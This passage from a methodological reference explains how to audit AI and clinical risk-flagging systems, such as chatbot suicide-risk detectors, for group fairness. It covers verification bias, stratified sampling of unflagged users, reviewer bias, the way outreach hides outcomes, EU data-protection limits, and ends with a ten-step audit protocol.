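The rule fails if the detector and the guesses depend on the same trait. Suppose the auditor guesses from dialect instead of names, and half of group B writes in a dialect that the detector handles badly. The detector finds 45 per cent of the dialect writers and 75 per cent of the others, so sensitivity for the whole group is still 60 per cent. If the auditor recognises only the dialect writers and puts everyone else in group A, the measured gap is 35 points instead of 20. To test for this, the auditor can compare the guesses with survey answers, separately for flagged and unflagged users. If the guesses are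 more accurate for one set than for the other, the simple correction is unsafe.

### Privacy-preserving matching

Sometimes another organisation already has the missing information. A health insurer may know which of its members have a disability, for example, while the chatbot company knows which of its users it flagged. Cryptographic methods allow them to combine the two without showing each other their records:

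1. Both organisations turn a shared identifier, such as an email address, into a code. They need a secret key or a special protocol for this, because anyone could reverse a simple code by running a list of known addresses through it.
2. A secure calculation matches the codes and counts the flagged and unflagged people in each group.
3. The auditor gets only the totals, often with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out a single person's data.

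The main source of error is failed matches. People who use a different email address for the chatbot or have no insurance won't match. If they are poorer or more private than other users, the matched sample won't represent all users. Noise is a problem for small groups, since an error of plus or minus 10 makes a count of 12 flags meaningless but hardly affects a count of 2,000.

The organisations can test the method on volunteers whose group they already know, to see whether some groups match less often. The company should also compare the flag rates of matched and unmatched users. A large difference would mean the results apply only to matched users.

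### Paired prompts

Paired prompts are the easiest of the four methods to use because they require no data on real users. The auditor writes a set of messages, makes copies that differ only in an identity cue, and compares the model's responses. Goel et al., Wang et al., and Guey et al. all used this method.

The main error in using cues to suggest a user's group is treating one cue as if it represented the whole group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of suggesting that a user was Black or white: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models and measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue.

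Two lists of Black first names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between dialect and the other cues was only 0.49. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it suggested. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of cue, but 0.66 between different cues for the same race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues made the answers more favourable to Black users and others less.

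*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity in seven models and found stronger bias with explicit cues than with subtler ones. People seldom begin a message by stating their race, so a test that relies on such statements may exaggerate the bias in ordinary use. Weeber and colleagues consider real conversation histories the most realistic cue.

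To test validity, the auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with several cues and see whether the gap keeps its direction and rough size. The auditor should also include a neutral statement, as Goel and colleagues did with "I'm a student", to check that the model isn't just reacting to an extra sentence. People who speak a dialect should check any text written in it.

Even a flawless paired test can't measure error rates in real use, because it uses the same messages for both groups. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of explicit messages about suicide and 40 per cent of vague ones, regardless of the user's identity. A paired test would show no gap. But if 80 per cent of at-risk users in group A write explicitly and only 50 per cent in group B do, the detector finds 80 per cent of group A and 65 per cent of group B.

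Paired prompts also leave out how common each kind of message is, what the company knows from earlier chats, and what its human reviewers decide. They can show whether a model reacts to identity, and they are useful for checking a new version before release. To measure sensitivity or positive predictive value, an auditor needs real conversations for which both the user's group and their actual risk are known.

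### EU limits on sensitive data

In the EU, three of these methods may involve data that a company can't normally use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age and language aren't on the list. A guess at someone's ethnicity from their surname probably falls under the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such a characteristic only indirectly.

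A voluntary survey can rely on explicit consent, but inference and matching usually can't, since they are most useful when nobody has asked the users. A new exception may help. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence, and added Article 4a on detecting and correcting bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the article lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data for this purpose if:

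- it is strictly necessary
- other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the provider limits reuse of the data and keeps them secure
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article also extends this option to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, so a chatbot company could probably use it even if its detector doesn't count as high-risk. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, was published on 24 July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026) and came into force on 27 July (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*).

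The "strictly necessary" test was disputed. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping it and limiting the exception to clearly defined cases, the National Law Review reports. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the final agreement reinstated the test.

A separate reform of the GDPR is under negotiation. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules for data in which codes replace names and other identifiers. The Council still has to reach a deal with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR continues to apply.

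The requirement that synthetic data would not be enough could be an obstacle, because a regulator might ask why a company doesn't just use paired prompts. The company would have a good answer if it wanted to measure missed cases, which paired prompts can't do, but a weaker one if it only wanted to know whether its model reacts to a name. The deletion rule will also make repeated audits harder, because a company that deletes its users' data after correcting a gap will have to collect it again to find out whether the next model has the same problem.

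## Finding missed cases and measuring what outreach does

A company that knows every user's group still can't calculate sensitivity from its flags alone, because the denominator includes the people it missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 600 flags in each of two groups, and the detector misses 50 cases in group A and 600 in group B. Sensitivity is 92 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, but the flags don't show this difference. An auditor also can't check equalised odds from flags alone, because it requires equal sensitivity across groups.

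A clinic eventually learns whether each patient came, flagged or not, but an AI company usually has only a reviewer's judgement of a conversation, and only for flagged users. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review for this feature only if the user has been warned that their contact may be notified. Reviewers therefore don't see the conversations that the detector missed.

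### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error that comes from checking true outcomes mainly in people who were flagged. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the true sensitivity is about 57 per cent.

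An AI service can make the same correction by reviewing a random sample of unflagged users. Suppose it has a million users and flags 10,000 of them. It reviews all the flags and confirms 1,200. It also reviews 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged users and finds two true cases.

1. The rate of missed cases in the sample is 2 / 10,000, or 0.02 per cent.
2. Among all unflagged users, that implies 0.0002 × 990,000 = 198 missed cases.
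3. Sensitivity is 1,200 / (1,200 + 198) = 86 per cent.

If the service had simply pooled everyone it reviewed, it would have got 1,200 / 1,202, or 99.8 per cent.

The corrected figure is very uncertain because it depends on two people. Finding two cases in the sample is compatible with about 24 to 715 missed cases overall, so sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 98 per cent. The estimate would have been 92 per cent with one case in the sample and 80 per cent with three. Finding none would not prove that the detector misses nobody. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study that reported a sensitivity of 100 per cent after correction because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70 per cent.

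The usual confidence interval formula hides this problem by treating all 1,202 confirmed cases as one random sample, which gives a range of 84 to 88 per cent. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains that the formula generally fails when auditors sample flagged and unflagged items at different rates, as they do here.

Positive predictive value and the false positive rate are easier to estimate than sensitivity. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) points out that positive predictive value, which is 12 per cent here, needs no correction because it concerns only flagged people. The false positive rate is 8,800 false flags divided by about 998,600 users without the outcome, or 0.88 per cent, and it would be almost the same with 24 missed cases or 715. Sensitivity is therefore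 the hard part of testing equalised odds when outcomes are rare.

### Sampling near the threshold

Most missed cases probably have scores not far below the threshold, so an auditor can learn more by reviewing more people in that range. The auditor divides unflagged users into bands by score, samples the bands closer to the threshold at higher rates, and scales the number of missed cases found in each sample up to the size of its band.

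*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested this method by auditing a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments. The filter was nearly 95 per cent accurate but caught only about a third of the toxic comments. A separate, stronger model sorted the remaining comments into bands. The best version of the method needed about half as many human labels as random sampling. A poor sorting model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which comments are toxic.

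In the service example, suppose 20,000 unflagged users score just below the threshold and 1 per cent of them are true cases. The ranges below are approximate.

| Unflagged users reviewed | True cases found | Estimated missed cases | Sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 2 | 198 | 86% | 63 to 98% |
| 2,000 near the threshold, 8,000 others | 20 and 0 | 200 | 86% | 65 to 91% |
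| 2,000 near the threshold, 30,000 others | 20 and 0 | 200 | 86% | 77 to 91% |

For the same 10,000 reviews, the range shrinks from 35 points to 26. Nearly all of the improvement is at the upper end, because finding 20 cases near the threshold means the number of missed cases can't be very small. The lower end hardly moves, because even when reviewers find no cases among 8,000 low scorers, there could still be several hundred among the other 962,000. Raising the lower end takes many more reviews of low scorers. Those reviews also matter for fairness, because people may score far below the threshold if the detector doesn't recognise how they describe distress.

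Each group needs its own sample, and a small group's sample must include a much larger share of its members. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of users and has the same rates as everyone else, with 60 confirmed flags and 10 missed cases among the 1,000 people just below the threshold. To raise the bottom of the range to 77 per cent, the auditor would need to review all 1,000 of those people and about 18,000 others. That is nearly 40 per cent of the group's unflagged users, compared with about 3 per cent for the service as a whole. An audit meant to protect a minority would then expose far more of its members' private conversations. To avoid this, a company could combine several months of data or accept a wider range.

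Wei and colleagues recommend using bands with equal numbers of items and taking a small pilot sample to decide how many more items to review in each band. For a fairness audit, it makes sense to set the bands separately for each group, in case the detector gives one group lower scores.

The sample may also need users' permission. If OpenAI read the unflagged conversations of people enrolled in Trusted Contact, it would go against what its help page tells them. It could ask for volunteers, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

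Scripted test accounts avoid the privacy problem because the tester knows which conversations should lead to a flag. But they measure sensitivity only for the scripts, and new accounts may be unrealistic. Alerts in Common Sense Media's tests seemed to depend on an account's history, so testers should build up some accounts over several weeks. They should also use the same scripts in several dialects and languages.

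### Whether reviewers judge groups alike

All these estimates treat the reviewer's judgement as the truth. That judgement can be biased in the same way as the health-care labels described earlier. No published study appears to have tested whether the people who review AI companies' flags apply the same standard to different groups.

Suppose group B has 1,000 true cases, of which the detector flags 600. If reviewers recognise only 60 per cent of both the flagged and the missed cases, they will count 360 flagged cases and 240 missed ones. Measured sensitivity is still 60 per cent, because both counts fall by the same proportion, but the group's flags look less reliable than they are. If reviewers know which conversations the detector flagged, they may be more likely to confirm those. If they recognised 90 per cent of the flagged cases and 60 per cent of the missed ones, measured sensitivity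 would rise to 69 per cent.

Medical researchers call a similar problem differential verification, where some patients get a different check from others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the best available follow-up test, and the researchers relied on a weaker check for the other 74. Using the better test mainly for positive results makes a scan look more accurate than it is. An AI company would make the same mistake if staff read flagged users' whole histories but only skimmed those in the unflagged sample.

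A blinded double review can detect much of this. Staff mix flagged and unflagged conversations and remove the scores, flags and user profiles. Two reviewers then judge each conversation separately. The auditor compares groups by how often the second reviewer confirms a case that the first considered serious. Overall agreement is a poor measure because nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless. If each reviewer marked one conversation in 10,000 as serious, and they chose different ones, they would agree 99.98 per cent of the time without agreeing on any serious case.

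Two reviewers can also share a bias. The auditor can test for this by giving some reviewers the original conversation and others a copy with the identity cue changed. Borderline conversations are best, since reviewers will probably agree about obvious ones. Detecting a difference between confirmation rates of 50 and 60 per cent takes about 385 conversations in each version.

Reviewers' false alarms matter most in the unflagged sample. In the service example, wrongly counting one harmless conversation as a third case would add 99 to the estimated number of missed cases and lower estimated sensitivity from 86 to 80 per cent. A panel of clinicians should therefore check every case reviewers find in that sample.

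### When help hides the outcome

When outreach works, a correct flag can look false, as with the patient who kept his visit because the clerk called. The effect can also create a gap between groups. The table uses the 1,000 appointments from the start of this reference, with 200 flagged patients. Two groups have identical risks and scores, but reminder calls prevent 10 per cent of flagged patients' missed visits in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

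| | No calls, either group | Group A with calls | Group B with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who miss their visit | 90 | 81 | 54 |
| Unflagged patients who miss their visit | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 45% | 41% | 27% |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 57% | 47% |

The model seems to work worse in group B only because the calls work better there. At MetroHealth, calls helped Black patients most, so an audit of the patients who got calls could have wrongly suggested that the model worked worse for Black patients.

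Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct for the effect by adding the prevented outcomes back:

Sensitivity = 1 − unflagged cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

In group B, that is 1 − 60 / (114 + 36) = 60 per cent, which is correct. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how many outcomes the intervention prevented. Health systems can sometimes get one from trials, but nobody has a comparable estimate for alerts from chatbots.

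Some actions help cause the outcome that a model predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die. The patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. Similarly, a police visit that made a frightened person violent could make a mistaken flag look correct.

Later help can't change a reviewer's label if the reviewer judges the conversation as it was before anyone acted. But when a company trains or tests its detector on what users do afterwards, the help they received can affect the labels.

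### Retraining on altered outcomes

When outreach lowers people's risk, a model retrained on the resulting outcomes can underestimate their risk without outreach. Suppose patients in a group each have a 60 per cent risk of missing a visit without a call and a 30 per cent risk with one, and the clinic calls everyone who scores at least 40 per cent. The first model scores these patients at 60 per cent, so the clinic calls them and only 30 per cent miss their visits. The retrained model scores them at 30 per cent, so the clinic doesn't call them and 60 per cent miss their visits, which brings their score back to 60 per cent at the next retraining.

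*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proved that scores can swing back and forth in this way even if every model fits its data perfectly. In the paper's simplified setting, each score depends on the one before it, because a higher score brings more help and so a lower risk. The scores have one balance point, where the score equals the risk that remains after people have acted on it. If a one-point rise in the score near that point lowers the risk by a point or more, the scores generally end up alternating between two values. If the response is weak enough, the scores settle, but the result is not generally the best use of the available help.

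### Recovering what would have happened

The simplest remedy is to use data from before anyone acted on the scores. A hospital can run a new model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside medical records, reports silent tests of 12 models. Their AUC was generally several points lower than in tests on past data. But pre-deployment data gradually go out of date, and pausing an established programme to collect more can leave its staff without work. An AI company can avoid a pause by running a new detector silently while the old one continues to trigger help.

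Another remedy is to choose at random who gets the outreach. Auditors can then test the model on the people who don't get it, whose outcomes the outreach hasn't changed. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes a way to use data from both groups. Averaging a model's AUC across the two groups can favour the wrong model, because a model that gives high scores to the people who benefit most from outreach will look worse once they have been helped. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the people who got outreach to resemble those who would and wouldn't have had the outcome without it. In their tests, this led to better choices between models than using the control group alone.

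A trial can randomise outreach and still give everyone some help. Flagel recommends micro-randomised trials, which randomise parts of the outreach each time there is a decision to make. A company could vary whether a follow-up message arrives after one day or three, or how an alert to a friend is worded. Flagel also suggests a stepped-wedge rollout, in which clinics start a programme at different times until all of them have it. A company could introduce its programme region by region, in random order. Trials that vary only timing or intensity show which version works better, but not what would have happened without any help.

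Comparing people just above and just below the threshold can show what outreach does without withholding help from anyone who would normally get it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the outreach. Suppose 2,000 users just above the threshold get an alert and 6 per cent later show serious signs of distress, compared with 9 per cent of 2,000 users just below it. The estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 4.6.

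As Liu and colleagues note, this method measures the effect only for people near the threshold, who may respond differently from people in obvious danger. If reviewers decide who gets an alert, crossing the threshold only makes an alert more likely, and the auditor has to account for that. Updates to the model or threshold also complicate the analysis, because earlier users' outcomes affect who gets help later. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the method for models and thresholds that change over time. A user who resents an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would look like recovery in the company's data.

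When staff can't help everyone near the cut-off, a lottery among those people is better still. Liu and colleagues call this a tie-breaking design and cite its use in choosing which unemployed people had to attend re-employment services.

With enough data, an auditor could ask whether the people who would benefit from outreach are equally likely to get it in every group. Liu and colleagues define a version of sensitivity for this:

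P(gets help | would do better with help, group)

Nobody can observe this directly, because each person either gets help or doesn't. The auditor can estimate it by assuming that help never makes anyone worse off. That assumption is reasonable for a reminder call but not for an alert to a parent who may be violent.

### The objection to withholding help

People in a control group may miss help that would have protected them. Liley and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Ansari and colleagues add that it grows once a model becomes part of normal care. A person in a suicidal crisis who misses that help could die.

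The objection is decisive for some kinds of help. If a user describes a plan for suicide, a helpline message is easy to provide and unlikely to do harm, so it should not be left out for the sake of an audit. The objection is weaker for alerts to parents and friends, and weaker again for police referrals, because these can do serious harm and there is little evidence about their effects. Using them for everyone without a trial is also an experiment, but it produces little evidence. A fair trial would give everyone the basic help, randomise only between options that independent clinicians consider equally defensible, and have a rule for stopping early.

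A reviewer who finds someone in danger in the sample of unflagged users has the same duty to record the judgement and then get help to that person at once. The sample should consist of recent conversations, because one from six months ago may be too old to act on.

### An audit protocol for an AI flagging system

1. **Set out the actions and limits.** List what can follow a flag, decide which error does most harm in each case, and set the largest acceptable gap between groups before looking at any results.
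2. **Define a true case.** Have clinicians write the definition, with borderline examples, and use it for flagged and unflagged conversations alike.
3. **Find out who belongs to each group.** Use the voluntary survey described earlier, and explain the audit to the people invited.
4. **Record every stage.** For one fixed version of the detector, keep the scores, flags, reviewers' decisions, alerts and times.
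5. **Draw the samples.** In each group, take flagged users and unflagged users from several score bands, including the lowest. Start with a pilot to see how many reviews each band needs.
6. **Review blind.** Use two reviewers per conversation, have a clinical panel settle disagreements and check every missed case, and act at once when someone is in danger.
7. **Calculate the error rates.** Weight each band by its size and report sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value with their ranges. If the range for a gap includes both zero and a gap above the limit, call the result inconclusive.
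8. **Follow cases to the end.** Count a true case as missed if a reviewer wrongly dismissed it or the alert came too late to help.
9. **Measure the effect of outreach.** Use lotteries near the threshold or randomised timing, look for harm as well as benefit, and compare the results by group.
10. **Retrain carefully and repeat.** Record who got which kind of help so that the next model doesn't mistake successful outreach for low risk. Repeat the audit whenever the detector, the threshold or the action changes.
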